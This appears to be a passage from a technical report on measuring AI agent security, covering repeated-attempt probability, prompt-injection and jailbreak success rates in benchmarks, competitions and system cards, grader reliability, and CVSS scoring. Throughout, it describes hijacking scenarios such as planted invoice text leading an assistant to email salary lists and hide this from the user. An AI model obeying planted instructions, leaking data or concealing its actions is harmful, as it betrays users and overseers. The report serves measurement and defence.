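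The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* is constant, and both assumptions need checking. If a model always gives the same response to the same context, sending one message 50 times is a single attempt, but repeating the message does help if the output is partly random. *p* can also change between attempts. It rises if the attacker learns from failures, as the password guesser does, so the formula understates her chances, and it falls if she runs out of ideas.

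A small test often cannot rule out values of *p* that are high enough to matter. If an assessor makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, *p* could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why the average rate is not enough

A tester usually runs attacks on many scenarios, such as different tasks with different planted instructions, and reports one average success rate. Suppose that average is 2%, but attacks succeed 40% of the time on one scenario in twenty and never on the rest. If an attacker makes 50 attempts on each scenario, at least one will almost certainly succeed on each vulnerable scenario and none will succeed on the others, so the attacker breaches only about 5% of scenarios. The formula with *p* = 0.02 predicts 64%.

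Using the average rate never underestimates how many scenarios will be compromised. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* bends downwards as *p* rises, so putting the average rate into it gives at least as high a result as averaging the curve over the real scenarios. That might reassure an operator, but an attacker who can choose the scenario does much better than the average. Once she finds the vulnerable one in the example, five attempts give her a 92% chance of success, far higher than the average rate of 2% would suggest.

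Real scenarios probably lie between these extremes, with a few easy ones, some hard ones and many that almost never fail. A beta distribution, which is a flexible way to describe quantities between 0 and 1, can represent such a spread. The last column below uses one with the same 2% average and a large share of scenarios very close to zero. (Its parameters are 0.2 and 9.8.)

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario at 2% | One in twenty at 40%, the rest at zero | Beta distribution with a 2% average |
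|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 5% | 61% |

A test with one attempt per scenario can't distinguish these three agents. In the last column, the share of breached scenarios keeps rising slowly, with no obvious limit. Because so many scenarios have a breach probability near zero on each attempt, the share that survives *k* attempts falls roughly in proportion to *k*^(−0.2). Once *k* is large, about 87% of the surviving scenarios remain unbreached after each doubling of the attempts. This is the same Pareto curve as in the intrusion data, with attempts in place of time. The expected number of attempts needed to breach a random scenario is infinite here, because the hardest scenarios dominate the mean. A mean time to compromise can be infinite for the same reason, so the median or the share breached after a stated number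 of attempts is safer to report.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found such curves in language models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the share of problems that models solved at least once often kept growing as the number of attempts increased across four orders of magnitude. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the pattern. On any single problem, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially with more attempts, as the simple formula implies. The slower power law appears only in the average across problems, and it requires a heavy tail of problems with tiny success rates. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated attempts to jailbreak models, that is, to get past their safety training.

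### Forecasting from small tests

If the spread of success rates determines the curve, a tester can estimate it from a modest number of attempts and then extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They fitted a beta distribution to the success rates and used 100 samples to predict the share of successes after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

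A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then receive billions, so the danger comes from rare queries that the test never included. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each test query, the probability that the model would respond with a particular unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and they extended this trend to forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

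Such methods suit an agent that meets a steady stream of ordinary web pages, some of them hostile. They are less reliable against someone trying to beat the forecast, because the extrapolation assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who finds a new technique changes the distribution. Littlewood and colleagues raised the same objection in 1993, noting that attackers can invent inputs nobody had thought possible. A beta distribution also assumes that every attack scenario has some chance of succeeding. If version B of the assistant had an information-flow rule that blocked salary lists from leaving, some scenarios would be impossible, and the fitted curve would keep rising past the true limit.

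### What limits the number of attempts

The formula allows any *k*, so a claim about exposure at 1,000 attempts is only useful if an attacker could make that many.

Detection is the most valuable limit. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise has some chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. If *d* is the overall probability that an attempt ends this way, an attacker who keeps going eventually succeeds with probability

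*p*/(*p* + *d*).

With *p* = 0.02 and no detection, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If *d* is also 0.02, she succeeds half the time, and if *d* is 0.10, she succeeds about 17% of the time. Detection can therefore protect an agent that is moderately easy to fool, provided that someone notices the failed injections. These are easy to miss because when the assistant ignores the paragraph in the invoice and writes an ordinary summary, the employee sees nothing wrong. An attacker is also hard to shut out if she can write again from a new address.

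Most published tests don't account for defenders cutting an attacker's attempts short. The networks AISI used before Zero Energy had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could fail as often as its budget allowed. Results from such tests are a better guide to what an attacker can do unnoticed than against a team that responds.

Rate limits slow an attacker down without changing the eventual outcome. If the company's mail system accepts five messages a day from each outside sender, the expected wait for a success at *p* = 0.02 is ten days. An attacker with ten addresses can expect to wait one day. A limit on the total number of attempts would protect the company better, since five attempts at 2% each have less than a 10% chance of producing a success, but a company can't easily impose one on strangers who send it mail.

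Attackers can also avoid all of the target's limits by practising elsewhere. If the supplier sells the same assistant to anyone, an attacker can buy a copy, try a thousand paragraphs on it and send the company only the best one. The company then sees a single attempt, with a much higher *p* than the first draft would have had. Littlewood and colleagues included such practice in their definition of effort, but a count of messages received omits it.

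An attacker can also make many attempts at once by sending the same email to many agents. Suppose a company has 500 employees, each with an assistant, and an outsider sends all of them the same invoice. If each assistant has a 2% chance of being hijacked, the expected number of hijacks is ten. If the attempts are independent, at least one is almost certain to succeed. But assistants that run the same model with the same instructions may react almost identically. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 500 are hijacked and a 98% chance that none are, which still averages ten. Independent attempts are worse for a company that worries about a single leak, while identical assistants are worse for one that could survive a few leaks but not hundreds.

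### Time to contain

Dehghantanha and Homayoun include time to contain among their proposed measures for agents and abbreviate it TTC, the same abbreviation Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt use for time to compromise. Time to compromise is how long an attacker takes to get in, so higher is better, while time to contain is how long defenders then take to stop the intrusion from doing further harm, so lower is better. Some teams measure time to contain from the break-in and others from its discovery. Measuring from discovery leaves out any time the attacker spent unnoticed.

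Fast containment helps most when an attack needs many steps after entry. The quickest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a security team that detected and cut off the intruder within an hour of entry would have had a good chance of saving the network. A hijacked assistant that keeps opening paid web services wastes money every hour it runs, so stopping it sooner saves proportionally more.

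The salary lists, however, can't be recovered once they have been emailed out, and Version B can find and send them within a minute or so of opening the invoice, before anyone could plausibly react. If the assistant has also saved the attacker's instructions as a note, restarting it doesn't contain the attack, because the note comes back with the next task. Someone has to find and delete the note before the attack can be counted as contained.

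## Attack success rates measured on agents

The formula for repeated attempts starts from *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Testers estimate *p* by attacking an agent many times and calculating the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal. Unlike a count of entry points, this rate changes when the developer swaps one model for another. It also changes with the attacker's skill and persistence and with how the tester defines success.

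### How an attack test works

A test of the office assistant would have five parts:

1. **A user task.** The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
2. **A planted instruction.** The tester hides text in an invoice in the inbox.
3. **An attacker's goal.** The salary lists should reach an outside address.
4. **A check on the attack.** After the run, a program searches the sent mail for a message to that address with the lists in it.
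5. **A check on the task.** The tester records whether the employee got a correct summary.

Testers also report how many tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack, because an assistant that refused to open any mail would get a perfect score if they measured only attack success.

*AgentDojo*, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, made this design standard. Each scenario in its four simulated environments pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The travel environment has 20 user tasks and 7 injection tasks, which make 140 possible pairs. In a messaging scenario, the user might ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, while the attacker wants the agent to copy every channel's messages to an outside website.

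The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and published its own version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*. It added more damaging goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Newer benchmarks cover kinds of agent that AgentDojo doesn't. WASP and OS-Harm, for example, test agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Researchers still use AgentDojo to test defences, but its built-in attacks are old.

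### Better attackers, higher rates

In January 2025, CAISI showed how much an agent's measured attack success rate depends on the attacks used. It tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

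CAISI then tried attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, attacks would have succeeded in practically all of them within 25 attempts, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than the average suggests.

The five tasks also differed in how harmful they were. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst involved stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at each task's rate as well as the average, because a low rate on a very damaging task can matter more than a high rate on a trivial one.

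Defences look much weaker under the same treatment. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers often get such results by reusing a fixed set of known attacks or by running a general-purpose attack program that they haven't adapted to the defence.

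Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers. Some attackers were programs that used gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search, and others were people, including more than 500 who joined an online competition. The team picked the method it thought most likely to work against each defence, and the attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

Two of the defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's own attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the evolutionary search raised the rates above 95% for both.

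Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. That is the right standard for testing a claim that a defence is robust. A company that wants to know how exposed its assistant is also needs to know how much computing power the attack used, because it can't infer from a 95% success rate after an extensive search how often an attack using far less would work.

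### Two public competitions

Competitions are the largest source of attacks by people. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran one in March and April 2025 with backing from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. They attacked directly, by typing to the agent, and indirectly, by planting text in data the agent read.

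More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Several different rates describe this one competition.

| What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Successes as a share of user sessions | 12.7% |
| The same, for direct injection only | 5.7% |
| The same, for indirect injection only | 27.1% |
| Target behaviours that participants eventually elicited from every model | 100% |

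All five figures are correct and describe the same agents, so a developer could advertise the first while a critic quotes the last.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most broke them on close to 100% with ten. These rates are higher than the competition's partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

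A second competition focused on indirect injection and also required attackers to hide what had happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered calling tools, coding and operating a screen. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

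The design makes the comparison between models fairly sound. Participants saw the models under random false names, so they couldn't single out a favourite target, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers each. However, the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models but left it on in Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others, and it isn't clear which group this favours.

Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Participants did have unusual advantages, since they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But each attacker could write only one passage and could not follow it up, and the number of successes was still rising in proportion to the number of attempts when the competition ended. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the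 results, so another group could have achieved higher rates.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse.

### Rates in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Few have reported how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker keeps trying. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three developers and found that Anthropic had published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google had not. An outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggested that a single success rate can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at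 baseline and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of prompt injection against coding agents in which the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also states in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

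A persistent attacker's chance of success depends on what the 0.41% is a share of. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the attacker almost always fails. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and all scenarios are equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰, or about 56%. That figure would be too high if the successes came from a few easy scenarios. The second reading is more likely, because the first would require a test with at least 241 scenarios.

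These figures also no longer describe Anthropic's newest model. The company replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next replacement, Fable 5.2, in November. Readers also can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 by comparing 0.41% with a number from another company's card, unless both companies used the same attacker, scenarios and budget.

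### Unsafe Action Rate

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a related measure, the Unsafe Action Rate. If *S* is the set of test scenarios, it is the share of them in which the agent takes any action that violates its policy:

UAR = (1/|*S*|) × Σ violation(*s*), summing over all *s* in *S*,

where violation(*s*) is 1 if the agent broke the policy in scenario *s* and 0 otherwise.

It differs from the attack success rate in two ways. An agent can break its policy without giving the attacker what he wanted, and vice versa. The set *S* also includes ordinary scenarios with no attack.

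Suppose a tester runs the office assistant through 100 scenarios with a planted instruction and 100 without. The attacker achieves his goal in 10 of the attacked scenarios. In 3 of those 10, the assistant only misreports a bank account in a summary, which the policy doesn't forbid. The other 7 break the policy. In 5 more attacked scenarios, the assistant emails the wrong file to an outsider, which breaks the policy but doesn't help the attacker. It also breaks the policy by accident in 4 of the scenarios without an attack. The attack success rate is 10/100, or 10%. The Unsafe Action Rate is (7 + 5 + 4)/200, or 8%. If the tester dropped the scenarios without an attack, the Unsafe Action Rate would rise to 12% for the same assistant.

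The Unsafe Action Rate is useful to an operator who cares about every forbidden action, whatever caused it. To measure exposure, the tester should report the attacked scenarios separately. The rate also depends on how well the policy is written, since an agent with no rules would score zero. Dehghantanha warns against confusing the rate with the Policy Adherence Rate, which is the share of *actions* that comply. An assistant that takes 50 actions in a task and leaks the salary lists in one of them still has a Policy Adherence Rate of 98% for that task.

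### When is an attack successful?

Two testers can watch the same run and disagree about whether the attack worked. For example, the assistant might draft the message to the outsider but stop before sending it, or it might send the lists and then tell the employee what it has done.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack succeeds only if a language model also judges that the agent's final reply concealed the action from the user. This scoring suits an operator who relies on employees to notice and undo mistakes. For anyone worried about leaks of data such as salary lists, it makes the success rate too low, because telling the user about a leak doesn't undo it.

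The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in that competition could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Looking for trends across competitions is therefore risky. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the 2025 competition, while the highest rate for any model in the next one was 8.5%. Agents may well have improved, but the organisers also changed the models, the scenarios and the denominator, and added the concealment requirement, so we can't tell from the lower rate how much agents improved.

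### Average and worst case

An attacker who can choose the scenario succeeds far more often than the average rate, as the earlier example of one weak scenario in twenty showed. In the 2025 competition, every model eventually failed on every target behaviour, although the great majority of attempts were unsuccessful.

For a design decision, the worst scenario is usually more informative than the average. If text planted in calendar invitations succeeds half the time and text planted everywhere else almost never does, the company should deal with the invitations, but an average of 3% would hide this. However, the worst case is unstable because it is the maximum over whatever the testers tried. It can only rise as they try more, so a developer who tests thoroughly will look worse than one who tests little.

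A tester can avoid much of this by publishing the rate for each scenario and each number of attempts. Readers can then calculate the average or maximum themselves and leave out scenarios that don't apply to their agent.

### Old attacks and trained models

A fixed set of attacks gives everyone the same test, but it loses value once developers have seen it. A model can learn to refuse those particular attacks, either because developers train it to or because the text has ended up in its training data. The success rate then falls without any change in how the model handles new attacks.

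Several of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* relied on training models on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues found none of the 12 robust.

Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models so that it could improve its defences. This is a good use of the data, but if those attacks later succeed less often, that is weak evidence of general improvement. The team withholds most of the attacks from the public, and the 2025 organisers likewise planned a private leaderboard. Continuing to collect new attacks is a more lasting remedy. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its indirect injection competition in April, June, July and August 2026.

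### Who grades the attempts?

270,000 conversations are too many for people to read, so programs do most of the grading. Some apply simple rules, such as checking whether the agent called the mail tool with the attacker's address. Others are language models that read the agent's reply and judge it.

Rules are consistent but can miss successful attacks. A rule that searches the assistant's sent mail, for example, would not detect salary data leaked through a web address. Rules can also overcount successes, as with the three that Costa and colleagues removed from FIDES's results.

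With a language model as grader, one needs to know how well it agrees with people. Plain agreement is misleading when successes are rare. If 2 attacks in 100 succeed, a grader that answers "failed" every time agrees with a careful human 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The lazy grader has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

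*Measurement Without Validity*, published in August 2026, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. In one comparison it cites, two people agreed at a kappa of 0.835. A single language model reached 0.567, a panel of three language models 0.432, and a program that searched for matching text only 0.049.

The 47% is not an estimate for attack tests, because the survey covers tests of agents in general, few of which involve attacks, and its author chose papers to illustrate different failings. Some of the 26 also graded by a single fixed rule, so agreement between graders doesn't apply to them. Still, the numbers are a reason to distrust small differences between low success rates. If the true rate is 0.5% and the grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the recorded successes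 will be mistakes.

Attackers make this worse, because a person or program rewarded for passing the grader may learn to fool the grader instead of the agent. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. To save work, Dehghantanha suggests having people check a random 10% to 20% of the results, and advises never letting an agent grade itself.

### The tested agent and the deployed one

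Many published attack success rates describe a model in a standard test environment. In the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, another language model sometimes generated the tools' responses, and the conversation was already under way when the agent took over. A company's assistant has different tools and instructions, and often extra defences.

The two versions of the office assistant use the same model, so testing the model alone gives them the same attack success rate. To measure any benefit from version A's approval step, the tester has to include that step and a person who reads drafts as carelessly as real employees do.

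Even the model can differ from the one named, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in the system card's own attack tests ran on the fallback. A test that bypassed the safeguards would have measured Fable 5.1 on those requests instead of the fallback.

Tests of complete products are becoming more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week Gray Swan competition that offered prizes for indirect prompt injections against production agents, including the software around the model. The results of such tests are closer to what an operator needs to know, but a product can change from week to week, and its attack success rate changes with it.

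### Which rates can be compared?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same well-defined quantity and each test is a valid way to measure it. A success rate from one attempt and a success rate from the best of fifty are different quantities, so a gap between them doesn't show that one attack is stronger or one system safer.

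The table applies these conditions to the rates above.

| Comparison | Same attackers and budget? | Same scenarios and definition of success? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (0.41%) and Opus 4.8 (2.09%) | Yes | Yes | Comparable for coding agents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) | Roughly | Yes | Comparable, with different reasoning settings |
| AgentDojo's attacks (11%) and new attacks (81%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No, deliberately | Yes | Comparable as attacks |
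| Indirect injection in the 2025 competition (27.1%) and the next one (up to 8.5%) | No | No | Not comparable |
| Fable 5 (0.41%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) | No | No | Not comparable |
| Two defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* | No | Not always | Not comparable, as Nasr and colleagues warn |

The last row shows a conflict between two good practices. An adaptive attacker gives a more realistic success rate, but each agent then faces different attacks. Using one fixed set of attacks for every agent avoids this, but the set quickly becomes too easy.

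A reasonable compromise is to test every agent against the same automated attacker, with the same knowledge and number of attempts, and let the attacker adapt within those limits. The test in the Fable 5 card, with 200 attempts per scenario, is an example. The resulting rate is specific to that attacker, so the tester has to name the program and its version. An attacker suited to one model's weaknesses will still make that model look worse, which is a reason to use several attackers.

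### How much the numbers vary by chance

Even a fair comparison needs enough trials. Dehghantanha recommends publishing confidence intervals, and suggests as examples a budget of 100 trials for each type of attack and a rule that blocks a new release if its Unsafe Action Rate rises by more than 2 percentage points. But 100 trials are too few to apply that rule reliably. If an agent's true rate is 5% both before and after an update, two runs of 100 trials will differ enough by chance to block the release about one time in five. Measuring the change to within 2 points at 95% confidence would take roughly 900 trials in each run.

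Li and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on 30 targets protected by their defence, PACE, and it failed on all of them. With so few targets, this result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

The usual formulas also assume that trials are independent. If a test makes 25 attempts on each of five tasks, treating the results as 125 independent trials gives an interval far too narrow for predicting what happens on a sixth task. The tester should resample whole tasks instead of single attempts. The resulting interval still accounts only for sampling variation, not for stronger attacks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger run of AgentDojo's old attacks would have produced a narrower interval around 11%, but the new attacks would still have succeeded 81% of the time.

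## How CVSS works and the documented criticisms of it

Scoring a software flaw with CVSS is much quicker than measuring an attack success rate, which takes hundreds of trials on one agent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Respondents reported a median time of five minutes per assessment. The assessor needs only a description of the flaw. That convenience helped make CVSS the industry's standard measure of severity, and OWASP's draft score for agents builds on it.

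### Eleven questions about a flaw

Version 4.0 came out in November 2023. Its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), defines eleven base metrics. Each metric is a question about the flaw, with a short list of permitted answers.

| Base metric | What the assessor decides | Answers, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
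| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get past built-in protections | Low, high |
| Attack requirements | Whether the attack depends on conditions that may not hold | None, present |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None, passive, active |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (three metrics) | How much of each the attack destroys | High, low, none |
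| The same three for other systems | How far the harm spreads | High, low, none |

The assessor assumes that the attacker knows all about the flaw and has a good idea of how the target is set up. Attack complexity doesn't include how long an attack takes or how many attempts it needs. Some attacks work only if the attacker acts in a brief gap between two steps of a program, and they may fail many times first. The assessor accounts for these under attack requirements instead.

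Two optional groups of metrics can change the base score. The threat group has one metric, exploit maturity, which records whether attackers are already using the flaw or someone has published working attack code. The environmental group lets the organisation that runs the software override any base metric's value and state how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score from the base metrics alone should be labelled CVSS-B, and one that uses all three groups should be labelled CVSS-BTE.

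### Ranked classes and interpolation

The base, threat and environmental answers can combine in about 15 million ways. The developers of version 4.0 sorted these combinations into 270 classes of roughly equal severity and asked experts to compare examples from different classes. They used the comparisons to rank the classes from least to most severe. Experts then decided where each severity band should begin in the ranking, keeping the bands compatible with version 3. Finally, the developers spread the classes in each band across its range of scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High. This produced a lookup table with one score for each class.

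Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) is a good example of an ordinary software flaw. It was a bug in Linux that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine overwrite files they had permission only to read, and so take control of the machine. Five groups of answers determine its class:

- **Attack vector, privileges and user interaction:** the middle of three levels, because the attacker needs an account on the machine but no help from another person.
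- **Complexity and requirements:** the more severe of two levels.
- **Harm to the machine, combined with how much its owner depends on it:** the most severe of five levels.
- **Harm to other systems:** the least severe of three levels, if the assessor counts only the machine itself.
- **Exploit maturity:** the most severe of three levels, which is also the default when nobody fills it in.

Interpolation then adjusts the score for the flaw's position within its class. For each group, the calculation takes the gap between the class's score and that of the next class down, and multiplies it by how far down its class the flaw lies. It skips any group that has no lower class, which for Dirty Pipe is harm to other systems. It then averages the results and subtracts the average from the class's score. In the other four groups, Dirty Pipe is at the top of its class in all but the first, where it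 is two steps down. If the first group contributed 0.4 points, for example, the average over the four would be 0.1, and Dirty Pipe would score 0.1 less than the top of its class.

### The weighted formula of version 3.1

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. It has no attack requirements metric, and user interaction is either none or required. Instead of the three questions about other systems, it has a Scope metric, which records whether the attack crosses a security boundary.

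Each answer has a numerical weight. For Dirty Pipe, the weights are 0.55 for a local attack, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.62 for low privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction. Confidentiality, integrity and availability each get 0.56, the weight for high impact. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines them as follows:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

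The sum is 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8, a High score. If an attack does cross a security boundary, the calculation is more elaborate. Writing *I* for the expression in square brackets, impact becomes

7.52 × (*I* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*I* − 0.02)¹⁵,

and the formula multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. The score can't exceed 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0.

### Weights without a justification

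The specification of version 3.1 doesn't explain why a local attack has a weight of 0.55 or why the formula contains a fifteenth power. According to Wunder and colleagues, *Towards Improving CVSS* (Jonathan Spring and colleagues, 2018) argued that nobody had justified the CVSS formula empirically or theoretically.

Critics object to the formula's arithmetic as well as its missing documentation. The answers to each question form an ordinal scale, and nobody has measured how much worse a network attack is than a local one. The formula still multiplies and adds the weights, and treats a step in attack vector as comparable to a step in confidentiality.

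The choice of weights can change which of two flaws ranks as more severe. Dirty Pipe, a local flaw, scores 7.8, while a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a server's data but change nothing scores 7.5. If the designers had given local attacks a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.55, local would still rank between physical (0.2) and adjacent (0.62), but Dirty Pipe would score 7.4, below the server flaw.

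*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring et al., 2022) explains where the weights came from. In 2014 and 2015, FIRST, the group that maintains CVSS, graded a set of real flaws by expert judgement. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation whose scores would fall in the right band for each flaw. They could not find one that fitted perfectly, so the specification allows a deviation of up to 0.5 points. FIRST did not publish enough of the data for anyone to repeat the exercise.

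The formula is therefore a curve fitted to expert opinion, and the fair test is whether it matches that opinion. Mell and colleagues, including Spring, ran this test for NIST. They took the 66 combinations of answers that account for 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared these in pairs, judging whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one. The researchers then looked for the set of scores closest to the CVSS scores that was consistent with the merged ranking.

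On average, the CVSS scores differed from that set by 0.13 points, and the largest gap was 0.40. Only one of the 66 combinations was in the wrong band. It scored 6.8 (Medium), but the experts' ranking put it at 7.2 (High).

These results support using the formula to rank common flaws. They give much weaker support for the size of the gaps between scores, because the researchers built the comparison scores from the CVSS scores and moved them only as far as the ranking required. The experts also belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, so the test can't show whether their shared opinion is right. Mell and colleagues accept that the arithmetic is "invalid in most cases" and defend the scores only for ranking flaws. The study doesn't support averaging the scores of 50 flaws, or calling a flaw that scores 8 twice as severe as one that scores 4.

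Version 4.0 answers part of the criticism by dropping the individual weights and ordering the classes directly from expert comparisons, using a procedure that FIRST describes step by step. But the final number still looks more precise than it is. Ranked classes are spread over the scores from 9.0 to 10.0, which shows their order but not how far apart they are. Interpolation also treats all steps within a metric as equal, so going from network to adjacent counts the same as going from adjacent to local. This does less harm than the old weights did, because the developers intended the adjustment to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

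### Assessors who disagree

A CVSS score is also only as reliable as the answers used to calculate it. Wunder and colleagues first asked experienced assessors which questions cause the most disagreement, then tested three of those questions: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. In their main survey, 196 participants each used version 3.1 to score four flaws from a set of eight.

The participants split on all three questions. For a flaw in Google Chrome that attackers exploit through a malicious web page, about 70% rated the attack vector as Network and 30% as Local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that requires the victim to open a file, about 60% chose Local and 40% Network. On Scope, participants split roughly 60 to 40 for every flaw the study examined.

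Participants disagreed about whether stored cross-site scripting requires user interaction. In this attack, an attacker plants code on a web page, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. The official guidance counts visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

The table shows how much this can matter by applying the version 3.1 formula to a flaw of this kind that anyone can exploit over the internet, with low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability.

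| Does visiting the page count as user interaction? | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Two people who agree about everything the flaw does can therefore score it 1.8 points apart, one rating it High and the other Medium.

The same person also often rates a flaw differently the second time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed in with two new ones, and 68% of them put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. One of Mell's twelve experts also repeated the NIST exercise, and the two attempts conflicted on 27.9% of the pairs.

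Participants' years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often they chose the officially correct answer. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

The splits probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole, because the researchers chose questions that experts had already called difficult. Wunder and colleagues cite an older survey of 384 participants, which used CVSS version 2 and flaws that were mostly chosen at random. In that survey, 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's.

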